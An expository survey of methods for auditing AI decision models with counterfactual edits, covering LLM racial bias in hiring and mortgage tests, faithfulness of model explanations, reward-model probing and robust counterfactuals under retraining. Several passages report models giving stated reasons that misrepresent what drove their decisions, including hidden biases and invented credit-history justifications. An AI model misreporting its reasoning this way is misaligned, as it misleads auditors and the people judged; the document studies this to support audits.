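Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models pairs of job candidates who differed only in name, one distinctively White and the other distinctively Black. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real American job postings and decided whether to call each candidate.

GPT-3.5, released in 2023, treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, calling only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. If the model were equally likely to favor either candidate, each count would be close to 698, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of all pairs.

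None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results are weak after accounting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear difference. A rule that race must not matter forbids a preference in either direction, so the nine models that favoured Black names still appear to break it.

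The total number of changed decisions is harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B treated the candidates differently in 15% of pairs, but most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues did not swap one White name for another, so we can't tell from their results how many decisions would have changed with any new name.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They made a second version of each application by replacing the neighbourhood's details with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's own finances unchanged. Three of the four models rejected the original version significantly more often than the altered one in most comparisons.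 The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones.

The researchers also added the intended rule to the prompt, telling the models that neighbourhood demographics must not influence the decision. Llama-3.1-8B's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly, from 4.1 to 4.6. A lender therefore can't assume that a model follows a rule just because the prompt states it.

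These figures may overstate what a real lender would see. The applications gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population as a number, which a lender could leave out. They also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Larger models might behave differently.

A result for one decision may not hold for another. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.1 points when choosing whom to call. Keita and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men when only the name, title and pronouns changed. The model versions and prompts may explain part of the difference, but an employer that uses a model for both tasks needs to audit both. As with the postcode field, these edits show only how a model uses a name.

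### Comparing stated reasons with behaviour

A language model, unlike most credit models, can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences. An auditor can compare those explanations with the edits to the input that change the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) calls explanations faithful to the extent that the concepts they mention are the ones that affect the answer.

Auditors can spot some false reasons without editing the input. In the mortgage audit, a version of Llama specialised for finance often cited credit history to justify refusals, although the applications contained none. Among applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that it refused both before and after the neighbourhood was changed to a White one, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the edited versions. Mistral-7B refused the two versions almost equally often but gave more reasons for refusing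 the originals, so an auditor who compared only decisions would have passed it.

Finding influences that a model leaves out takes more work. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. One language model reads a few sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A judging model discards attributes whose edits change something else as well.
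3. The model under audit decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The method reports an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In step 2, the judging model rejected 42% of the proposed attributes, which shows how often automatic edits go wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. Two Gemma models favoured applications that suggested good English, by 3.5 and 4.8 points, without citing language ability. None of the earlier studies that the researchers built on had tested for this preference, so the method can find some faults that no auditor has named, but it misses anything the first model doesn't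 propose.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes. The method found the bias in 34 of the 40 cases where they told the model to hide it, and correctly left the bias out of its reports in all 40 cases where they told the model to state it openly.

An auditor can also start from a strange answer and look for its cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this by editing the prompt and collecting 30 answers to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. It made the error in 26 of 30 answers when the code named two parameters "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the names were "a" and "b". The code did the same thing either way, so the names had caused the error.

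Explanations can still be useful if they help people predict what a model will do. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, an idea that Chen and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had other models predict a model's answer to a slightly changed case, first without and then with that model's explanation of its original answer. They measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

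Across 18 models, explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, but about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An auditor checking that sex made no difference would have accepted the stated principle, but the swap showed that sex affected the choice.

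An auditor should use explanations to choose which edits to try, then judge the model by the results. Access to the model's internals might not replace testing the edits. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

The easiest way to get a counterfactual from a language model is to ask for one. The model might generate the claim that it would have approved the applicant at an income of 43. The auditor then has to check whether the model does approve the applicant at that income and whether a smaller change would have been enough.

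Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both. They used three prediction tasks with two to four features each, such as guessing from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could ask the model about every one and find the true nearest counterfactual.

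When simply asked for a counterfactual, seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but it changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time, but on average they overshot the nearest one by 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the task. When explaining what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available in 46% of cases.

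When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the nearest counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task.

Both errors would mislead an auditor, because a counterfactual that is too far from the original input hides the model's real threshold, and one that changes too little doesn't change the model's output as claimed.

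The check must take place in a new conversation. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) finds that a model's answer to its own counterfactual depends heavily on whether the original answer and the request for a counterfactual are still in its context. A model could appear consistent only because the context contains the expected answer.

In later work on ordinary text, Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models do better at validity, measured by how often a model's edit changed its own answer. On film reviews, the rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and Qwen-2.5 72B reached 94%. Across their experiments, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. They measured how much text the edits changed, but could not tell whether a smaller edit would have worked.

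In another test, models were asked to list the decisive words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and matched the words that human readers had marked as important. But for Qwen-2.5 72B on film reviews, the share of edits that changed the model's answer fell from 94% to 83%, so they were less reliable as evidence about the model even though they looked more sensible to people.

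One possible reason for these failures is that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour. In the 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. The model calculated distances correctly but referred to the classifier as if it were a separate system.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt not covered in training. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the improvement may not reflect any special self-knowledge. In the 2026 study, by contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by stronger outside models.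 Whether models have special self-knowledge remains an open question, but an audit doesn't depend on the answer, because any model can propose an edit and the auditor can test it.

### Testing what a reward model rewards

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. If the reward model scores long answers highly when the developer wanted accurate ones, the language model may learn to pad its answers. Counterfactual edits can reveal this kind of misspecification before it affects the language model.

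*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) starts with two answers to the same question, one of which the reward model prefers. The method rewrites each answer in several ways and compares the rewrites with the originals to see which reverse the preference and which leave it intact. Sorting many rewrites by the quality they change shows which qualities affect the reward model's preferences, and a developer can compare these with the intended rule. For example, if adding a sentence that repeats earlier content to the rejected answer reverses the preference, the reward model is giving higher scores for padding.

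*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a small language model to explain a reward model's preferences, and tests each explanation with edits. If the explanation is that the reward model scores concrete examples higher, adding one should raise the score and removing one should lower it. On one reward model, the explanations passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's explanations. Because they failed at least one test more than half the time, a developer should run the edits before acting on an explanation.

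A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat each request. But rewriting an answer can change more than the property being tested. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a long answer scores 5.0 and a version shortened by a rewriting model scores 3.8, which suggests that length adds 1.2 points. The same model then lengthens the short version, and the result scores 4.6. Both rewritten versions share the model's style, so the difference between them, 0.8, is a better estimate of the effect of length. The remaining 0.4 of the original difference comes from the rewriting itself.

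## Does a counterfactual still hold after the model is updated?

The tests so far treat the model as fixed, but a lender may retrain its model several times a year. A counterfactual from the old version may then be false for the new one. An applicant who raises their income to the figure in the lender's letter could be refused again, and an auditor who relies on the letter could draw conclusions about a model the lender no longer uses.

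Nearest counterfactuals are especially easy to invalidate because they lie on the decision boundary or just past it. Our applicant's counterfactual income of 43 gives a score of exactly 30, the lowest score the deployed model approves. If retraining raises the threshold to 30.1, the model refuses the applicant at an income of 43. The table shows how much a margin above the threshold helps if retraining shifts the applicant's score up or down by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1.

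| Income | Score under the current model | Chance that the retrained model approves |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 30 | 50% |
| 44 | 31 | 84% |
| 45 | 32 | 98% |
| 46 | 33 | 99.9% |

An income of 45 would be good advice for the applicant but would mislead an auditor, because it is 8 above the rule's threshold of 37, while the model's real threshold is only 6 above the rule's. With the same margin of 2, a model that followed the rule perfectly would have a counterfactual of 39, and the auditor could mistake the margin for a violation.

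### Robust to which changes?

Even a robust counterfactual, built to stay valid after the model changes, can't survive every change, since a lender could start refusing everyone. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore define robustness relative to a family Q of changed models:

R(x′) = the probability that a model drawn at random from Q gives x′ the desired decision.

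Q might contain every model the lender could get by retraining on the same data with a new random seed. In the table above, Q is the set of random shifts, and an income of 44 has a robustness of 84%. Methods for generating robust counterfactuals differ mainly in how they represent Q.

### Bounded changes to the parameters

Upadhyay and colleagues introduced an early method, ROAR, in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). ROAR searches for the counterfactual that does best under the worst model change within a set limit. If retraining can move each weight in the loan model, and the threshold, by at most 0.02, the worst case is an income weight of 0.98, a debt weight of −0.52, a postcode penalty of 6.02 and a threshold of 30.02. The applicant then needs an income of 44.2. With a limit of 0.05, they need 46.1.

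The worst case is easy to calculate for a linear model. For a neural network, ROAR uses a linear approximation around the input, so its result isn't guaranteed to hold for the network.

In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) show how to prove that a counterfactual for a neural network will survive bounded changes to the network's parameters. They replace each parameter with an interval that extends δ on either side of its current value, then use a mixed-integer solver to calculate a lower limit on the network's output for the counterfactual. If that limit is high enough for the desired decision, no change within the intervals can invalidate the counterfactual. Their method, RNCE, finds the nearest training case that passes this test and can then move it towards the original input as long as it still passes.

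The certificate covers every network with the same architecture whose parameters all stay within δ of the current ones, so it suits small updates to an existing network. If the lender retrains from scratch, the parameters can end up arbitrarily far away, so Jiang and colleagues choose δ by experiment. They retrain ten networks and raise δ until every counterfactual in a validation set still holds in all ten. The δ they needed was only about as large as the parameter change from updating the original network on 2% of the new data. This suggests that a certificate for small changes can also help with larger ones, but the proof doesn't cover them.

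*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether some bounded change to a network's parameters would invalidate a counterfactual is NP-complete, which makes exact checking hard. The paper's method, APΔS, instead tests random changes within the bound. In one typical setting, it tries 1,378 changes and accepts the counterfactual only if it stays valid under all of them. If 0.5% of the possible changes would invalidate the counterfactual, its chance of passing would be about 0.1%.

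Some other guarantees cover parameter changes of any size, provided that the model's predictions stay the same on average. Marzari and colleagues show that neither family of changes contains the other, so a guarantee for one may fail for the other. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) describes another approach, from Turbal and colleagues, whose guarantees apply to an approximation of the set of models that perform about equally well.

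### Nearby stability, sampled models and Bayesian bounds

RobX, which Dutta and colleagues published in 2022, uses only the current model. It queries the model at random points around a candidate counterfactual, averages the predicted probabilities of the desired decision and subtracts their standard deviation. If the result is below a chosen threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards a training case that meets it. The method assumes that a point deep inside a stable region will probably still get the desired decision after retraining.

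*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents a method called BetaRCE. The user first declares a family of model changes, such as new random seeds, resampled training data or different architectures. BetaRCE then trains 32 models from that family and counts how many give the counterfactual the desired decision. This count is used to calculate a lower limit on the share of the whole family that would give that decision. To guarantee a share of at least 90% with 95% confidence, all 32 models must give the desired decision, because a single exception would reduce the limit to about 88%. If a counterfactual fails this test, a Growing Spheres search looks for a nearby one that passes. The same 32 models can be reused for every applicant.

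The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the declared family. Stępka and colleagues found that counterfactuals often still held when the user declared the wrong family, but robustness sometimes fell by as much as 4 percentage points when the actual change was resampled data.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, describe the model's parameters with a probability distribution, which shifts when the model learns from new data. They prove that

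new confidence ≥ old confidence − 2√(D/2),

where confidence is the average probability of the desired decision. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution has shifted. A counterfactual with 95% confidence stays at or above 50% as long as D is no more than about 0.101. But nobody can measure D until the update has taken place, and Duell and Fan found that the bound is informative only for small updates. In their main test, they added 1% of the training data at a time and adjusted only the network's final layer, with a very low learning rate.

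Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) propose another method, CROCE, in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They train 40 models on resampled data and average the models' probabilities for the desired decision, then search for a close and realistic input where this average should reach a level γ set by the user. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased robustness from 92.9% to 97.7% in the harder of two tests, but put the counterfactuals about 48% farther from the original inputs.

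| Method | How it represents change | What its guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Worst bounded change to a linear model or approximation | No certificate for a neural network |
| RNCE | Every parameter change up to δ | All networks with the same architecture and parameters within δ |
| APΔS | Random parameter changes up to δ | A stated share of those changes, at a stated confidence |
| RobX | Stability of the current model near the counterfactual | No certificate for retrained models |
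| BetaRCE | Models sampled from a declared family | A stated share of that family, at a stated confidence |
| Duell and Fan's method | A shift in the distribution of parameters | A minimum confidence that depends on the size of the shift |
| CROCE | Average probability across 40 resampled models | No formal guarantee |

### A common test of eight kinds of change

Developers usually test a robust method on changes they chose themselves, so their published scores are hard to compare. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six robust methods (ROAR, RNCE, APΔS, RobX, BetaRCE and RBR, which is designed to handle shifts in the data) on the same changes. For comparison, they included two ordinary methods: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, and a lookup of the nearest real case with the desired decision.

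The four datasets covered breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC. For each dataset, the researchers trained five neural networks, then made 25 versions of each network for each kind of change. The methods generated their counterfactuals without access to these versions. The table shows how often the changed networks disagreed with the originals on test cases.

| Kind of change | Predictions that changed |
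|---|---|
| Retraining on a bootstrap sample (cases drawn from the training data with replacement) | 4.92% |
| Different architecture | 4.69% |
| New random initialisation | 4.57% |
| Flipping 1–10% of training labels | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Adding new data | 2.18% |
| Deleting 1–10% of the training data | 1.87% |
| Bounded random changes to the parameters | 0.95% |

RNCE and APΔS therefore certify counterfactuals against the kind of change that affected predictions least. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after bounded changes to the parameters, but only 16% did after a change of architecture and 11% after a new initialisation. The lower rates don't contradict the certificate, which doesn't cover the last two changes.

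A survival rate of 11% is surprisingly low, because a random shift of the boundary should leave about half of the counterfactuals on it valid. One likely reason is that the search picks inputs that one particular network accepts only because of a quirk in its boundary. Networks that start from a different initialisation don't share this quirk, so most of them reject the same inputs.

An auditor could use this to investigate the cause of a fault. If the fault reappears in most networks that the provider retrains with new seeds, it probably comes from the data or the labels, as the postcode penalty would. If it disappears, it may be specific to one training run. The deployed model breaks the intended rule in both cases.

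APΔS failed when its bound on parameter changes was widened to cover networks retrained from scratch. On the breast-cancer and diabetes data, a small update moved the network's parameters by less than 0.01, whereas independently trained networks differed by 0.62 to 0.96. With a bound that wide, APΔS found no counterfactual for any case the researchers tried. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters, so the distance between their parameters is a poor measure of how much their predictions differ.

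Counterfactuals from other methods remained valid more often after retraining. For every combination of dataset and change, more than 91% of BetaRCE's counterfactuals remained valid, as did at least 95% of RNCE's and at least 99.4% of RobX's. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that RNCE's certificate doesn't guarantee this result, and that a different way of retraining could invalidate many of its counterfactuals.

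### What a robustness score leaves out

RobX got its near-perfect scores by moving further from the original input. The table gives the results for HELOC, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, averaged over the features.

| Method | Valid counterfactuals that survived | Requests that produced a surviving counterfactual | Distance |
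|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| Nearest real case | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 65.2% | 0.487 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Moving a counterfactual farther from the original case doesn't ensure that it will still hold after the model is updated. RobX's strict setting produced counterfactuals 43% farther away than its balanced setting did, without any visible gain in robustness. The nearest real case was more than twice as far away as APΔS's counterfactual, yet it was less likely to remain valid.

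A robustness score can also hide failures, because it counts only counterfactuals that were valid for the original model. On the wine data, ROAR returned a candidate for every request, but only 72.8% of the candidates were valid. Of those, 93.1% remained valid after the model changes, so only 67.8% of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid both before and after. An auditor who saw only the 93.1% would not know that more than a quarter of the candidates were false statements about the original model.

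Coverage, the share of requests for which a method returns any candidate, matters for a similar reason. On the breast-cancer data, APΔS ran out of time on an average of 9.6% of requests. If the model behaves oddly on the cases a method can't handle, an auditor needs to know which cases those are. A provider that reports robustness should therefore also report coverage, validity for the original model and distance.

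Results can vary widely between studies. ROAR's robustness on the diabetes data was about 93% in the September benchmark but about 41% in tests by Stępka and colleagues, where its counterfactuals were also more than ten times as far from the original inputs as those from Growing Spheres. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that, for a neural network, the average distance of ROAR's counterfactuals could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset. *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce 72 of ROAR's published figures and came within 15% on 36 of them. The validity figures mostly matched, but the figures for how large a change each counterfactual required often did not.

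RobX's robustness also depends on its stability threshold. In the CROCE study, the default version used the lowest threshold that still gave valid counterfactuals, and its robustness was only about 43% on HELOC with logistic regression. With the highest such threshold, robustness rose to over 99%, but the counterfactuals' distance from the original inputs more than tripled. An auditor who knows that a provider used RobX can therefore infer little about robustness without also knowing the threshold.

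### Continuous change

Small updates can together invalidate a counterfactual even if each one is harmless. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026), Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba studied models that keep learning while the relation between inputs and outcomes gradually changes. They trained each model on 1,000 artificial cases, generated counterfactuals with RobX and then trained the model on 2,000 more cases. The table shows how many of the original counterfactuals were still valid at the end.

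| Artificial data stream | Logistic regression | Adaptive decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane, in which the boundary slowly turns | 29% | 35% |
| Sine | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 100% | 99% |

The losses built up gradually over the stream. These figures exclude cases that the updated model would approve without any change, since those no longer need a counterfactual. On SEA, RobX's margin was large enough to keep its counterfactuals valid, but those from Growing Spheres lost validity.

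The researchers also propose a way to repair old counterfactuals. The simpler of their two versions runs after every ten new cases:

1. If the updated model now gives the original input the desired decision, retire the counterfactual.
2. If the counterfactual is still valid and the model gives the desired decision a probability of at least 0.6, leave it alone.
3. Otherwise, find similar recent cases that had the desired outcome and that the model classifies correctly. Work out the direction towards the area where they are most concentrated.
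4. Combine this direction with a pull back towards the original input, at half the strength, and move the counterfactual a short step.

The second version replaces the direction in step 3 with an estimate of where the desired probability rises fastest, which it gets by querying the model at random nearby points. It also occasionally steps towards recent cases.

The simpler version kept 99% to 100% of counterfactuals valid on all three streams, and the second version kept 95% to 100% valid. With the adaptive tree on Rotating Hyperplane, 200 rounds of simple repairs took 2.4 seconds, while generating new counterfactuals once with RobX took 8.4 seconds. Kostrzewa and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because the streams were artificial, with few features and gradual changes.

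Repairing an old counterfactual is more useful for advising applicants than for auditing. With logistic regression on Rotating Hyperplane, the repaired counterfactuals were about twice as far from the original input as new ones generated by Growing Spheres (0.57 compared with 0.28). An auditor who wants to locate the model's current decision boundary should run a new search after each update.

### Records an auditor needs

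Suppose a lender tells an applicant in March that the model would have approved them at an income of 43, and an auditor finds in September that the model refuses them at that income. The explanation may have been false when the lender gave it, or the model may have changed since. The auditor can tell which only by querying the March version. An explanation is evidence about one version of a model, so the lender has to keep that version, or place it with a third party, for anyone to check the explanation later.

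The record should also include the original input, the counterfactual, the date and every search setting. If the lender used a robust method, it should also record the set of model changes that method allowed for. Without this information, an auditor who sees an income of 45 can't tell how much of the gap from 37 is a safety margin. The lender could avoid the problem by recording both the nearest counterfactual, for audits, and a more robust one, for the applicant.

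A clean audit of one version doesn't show that the next version is clean either. In the September benchmark, retraining on a bootstrap sample changed 4.9% of predictions, while the postcode penalty in the loan example changes only 1% of decisions. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that routine retraining could easily introduce or remove a fault of that size.

As long as the intended rule stays the same, the auditor can repeat tests that come directly from it without a new counterfactual search, for example by submitting the same application with an income of 37 to every new version. A test that restores a forbidden feature to its original value needs a new counterfactual each time, because the old one may no longer be near the boundary. Even if a new version passes, the lender still has to deal with the applicants whom the March version wrongly refused, and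 it needs the March records to find them.

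## Using counterfactuals to detect and describe drift

Submitting an income of 37 to every new version of the loan model shows whether the postcode penalty is still there, but not whether it has grown. Suppose an update raises the penalty from 6 to 8. The model refuses our applicant at 37 both before and after the update, so the test result is the same. But the nearest counterfactual moves from an income of 43 to 45, which shows that the penalty has grown by 2.

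Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Hatherley argues that counterfactual explanations can't reduce this opacity, because each one describes only the current version. That is true of a single counterfactual, but an auditor who has kept the counterfactual from the old version can compare it with the new one.

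Explaining a change also takes more information than detecting it. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, point out that one drifting feature is enough to detect drift, but a good explanation should cover every drifting feature. Concept drift can mean a change in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes, and both differ from a change in the model. The table compares what three kinds of monitor would probably show a lender.

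| What changed | Monitor of applicants' data | Accuracy on past loans | Stored counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More applicants come from flagged postcodes | Detects it | Little change | All still hold |
| An update raises the penalty from 6 to 8 | No change | Little change, because refused applicants have no repayment record | Some fail for flagged applicants |
| A recession makes similar applicants more likely to default | No change if incomes and debts stay the same | Falls once borrowers default | All still hold |

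In the third case, the model follows the same rule as before, but the rule now serves its purpose less well. Stored counterfactuals can't reveal this, so they don't replace the other monitors.

### Why monitoring needs fragile counterfactuals

An applicant wants a counterfactual that still works after the next update, but an auditor monitoring the model wants one that stops working as soon as the rule changes. The table shows how the model treats our applicant at four incomes, with debt and postcode fixed.

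| Income submitted | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 6 (current) | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37, the rule's threshold | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 42, just below the model's threshold | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 43, the nearest counterfactual | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 46, a robust counterfactual | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The counterfactual at 43 fails when the penalty rises to 8, which alerts the auditor. The robust one at 46 passes unless the penalty exceeds 9. If the penalty falls to 4, the outcome at 43 stays the same and only the outcome at 42 changes. The auditor should therefore store a point on each side of the decision boundary.

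Kostrzewa and colleagues' experiments with drifting data show the same conflict. On the SEA stream, an auditor who had stored only RobX's robust counterfactuals would have seen almost no sign of the drift, whereas counterfactuals from Growing Spheres would have revealed it. The researchers' repair method also retires a counterfactual once the model approves the original application. An auditor should record when this happens, because it means the decision has changed.

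Stored points can also reveal changes that affect very few decisions. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. With one applicant in ten in a flagged postcode, the penalty of 6 changes one decision in 100. If applicants are evenly spread around the threshold, raising the penalty to 8 changes about one more decision in 300. The compatibility score would be about 99.7%, which looks reassuring despite the larger penalty.

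An auditor who compared the two versions' decisions on random applicants would need about 900 applicants for a 95% chance of including one whose decision changed. With stored points on both sides of the boundary, 29 random applicants would be enough, because the shift shows up for any flagged applicant, even one whose decision stays the same. The auditor would have to run 29 searches first.

### A monitoring procedure

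These points suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose a random sample of applicants, both approved and refused. For each one, find the nearest counterfactual under the current version and store a point just on either side of the boundary, along with the search settings.
2. Submit the stored points to every new version.
3. Where a decision has changed, run the search again on the new version with the same settings.
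4. Compare the old and new changes to the input, looking at their size, their direction and each feature separately.
5. Compare both with the change that the intended rule would require.

The rule requires our applicant to earn 3 more, while the old version of the model requires 9 more and the new version 11 more. The excess over the rule has grown from 6 to 8, so the update has moved the model further from its intended rule. If applicants in unflagged postcodes still need exactly what the rule requires, postcode is the likely cause. Comparing both versions with the rule matters because a repair would also change the results. If the lender removed the penalty, for example, the model would start approving the applicant at an income of 42.

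Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Kostrzewa and colleagues rechecked stored counterfactuals as a model changed, but their aim was to measure how long advice stays valid. Other studies have compared counterfactuals before and after a change, as in steps 3 and 4. Two other parts, storing points on both sides of the boundary and comparing the results with a written rule, are inferred from the loan example, as is the idea that the five steps would work well together on a real lender's model.

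### Explaining a change in the data

Early work used counterfactuals to explain changes in data, without examining a decision model. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, start from data that a drift detector has already divided into periods. Their method then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict which period each record comes from.
2. Score each record by how confidently the classifier can date it.
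3. Group the high-scoring records and choose a typical one from each group.
4. Pair each typical record with a similar record from another period, and show the user how they differ.

The score for a record x is

i(x) = 1 − H(x) / log n,

where n is the number of periods and H(x) is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. With two periods, a record that could equally well come from either scores 0. One that the classifier places in the later period with 90% probability scores 0.53, and one it can date with certainty scores 1. Hinder and Hammer prove that, if the probabilities are correct, the average score is zero exactly when there is no drift.

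They tried the method on Australian electricity data from before and after May 1997, when a new national market allowed states to trade power. The paired records differed in Victoria's demand and in the power transferred between states, which is consistent with the market change. However, the test was easy because the older records contained constants instead of real values for these features.

They also used images of handwritten digits, where 1 and 3 appeared only before the change, 7 and 8 only after it, and 4 throughout. The method correctly ignored the 4s and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s.

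In *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022) measured how often counterfactuals identify the right feature. They simulated a faulty sensor by altering one feature in weather data, then checked which features the counterfactuals changed unusually often. When the fault set the feature to zero, the method identified it perfectly in all 100 runs. The average F1 score was 0.90 to 0.92 when the fault added a constant and 0.80 to 0.87 when it added random noise. In the hardest tests, the researchers had wrongly marked 40% of the samples as unaffected. Every run contained a fault, so the results don't show how often the method would flag a feature when nothing had changed.

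A method that looks only at applicants' data would miss the higher postcode penalty, because the update doesn't change who applies. An auditor could fix this by adding the model's decision to each record. A refusal at an income of 44, with a debt of 14 and a flagged postcode, could come only from after the update.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, compare an old model directly with a new one. They compute a counterfactual for the same input under each model, then measure the difference between the two counterfactuals. They do this even when both models make the same decision, because the reasons for it may differ.

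One of their measures is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. If v is the change that the old model requires and v′ is the change that the new model requires, then

cos θ = (v · v′) / (‖v‖ × ‖v′‖).

The cosine similarity between two models' counterfactual changes ranges from 1 for changes in the same direction to −1 for changes in opposite directions. Artelt and colleagues show that, for linear models and straight-line distance, it also gives the angle between the two models' weights.

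Important changes to a model can leave the cosine at or near 1. In the loan model, with the postcode flag treated as a number, raising the postcode penalty from 6 to 8 gives a cosine of 0.999, because postcode already dominates the direction of the change. Removing the penalty gives 0.18. Raising the approval threshold from 30 to 32 gives exactly 1, since every weight stays the same. The cosine is therefore more useful for detecting that a feature has entered or left the rule than for detecting that an existing penalty has grown. To detect a larger penalty, the auditor has to compare the features one by one.

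This comparison can also raise a false alarm. If an update changes a borderline applicant's result from refusal to approval, the nearest counterfactual now points towards refusal, so the cosine is close to −1 even if the boundary has barely moved. Artelt and colleagues' definition avoids this by comparing only inputs that both models classify correctly.

In one experiment, they trained a model of Boston house prices on areas with low nitrogen-oxide pollution and then retrained it on all areas. The counterfactuals differed almost entirely in the pollution feature, as the researchers expected.

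A test on the German Credit data was closer to an audit. Artelt and colleagues trained a decision tree on applicants aged 35 or under, then retrained it with older applicants included. In a few cases, the new tree refused an applicant but would have approved the same person for a larger loan. The researchers judged this inappropriate. A lender with a written rule that asking for less must not reduce an applicant's chance of approval could have flagged these cases automatically.

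They then retrained the tree with constraints meant to keep earlier counterfactuals valid, which can be added as labelled training examples. This removed nearly all the unwanted cases. A lender could use the same technique to prevent an update from introducing a known fault. But if the lender trains on the auditor's stored points, passing those points is no longer much evidence about the rest of the model, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.

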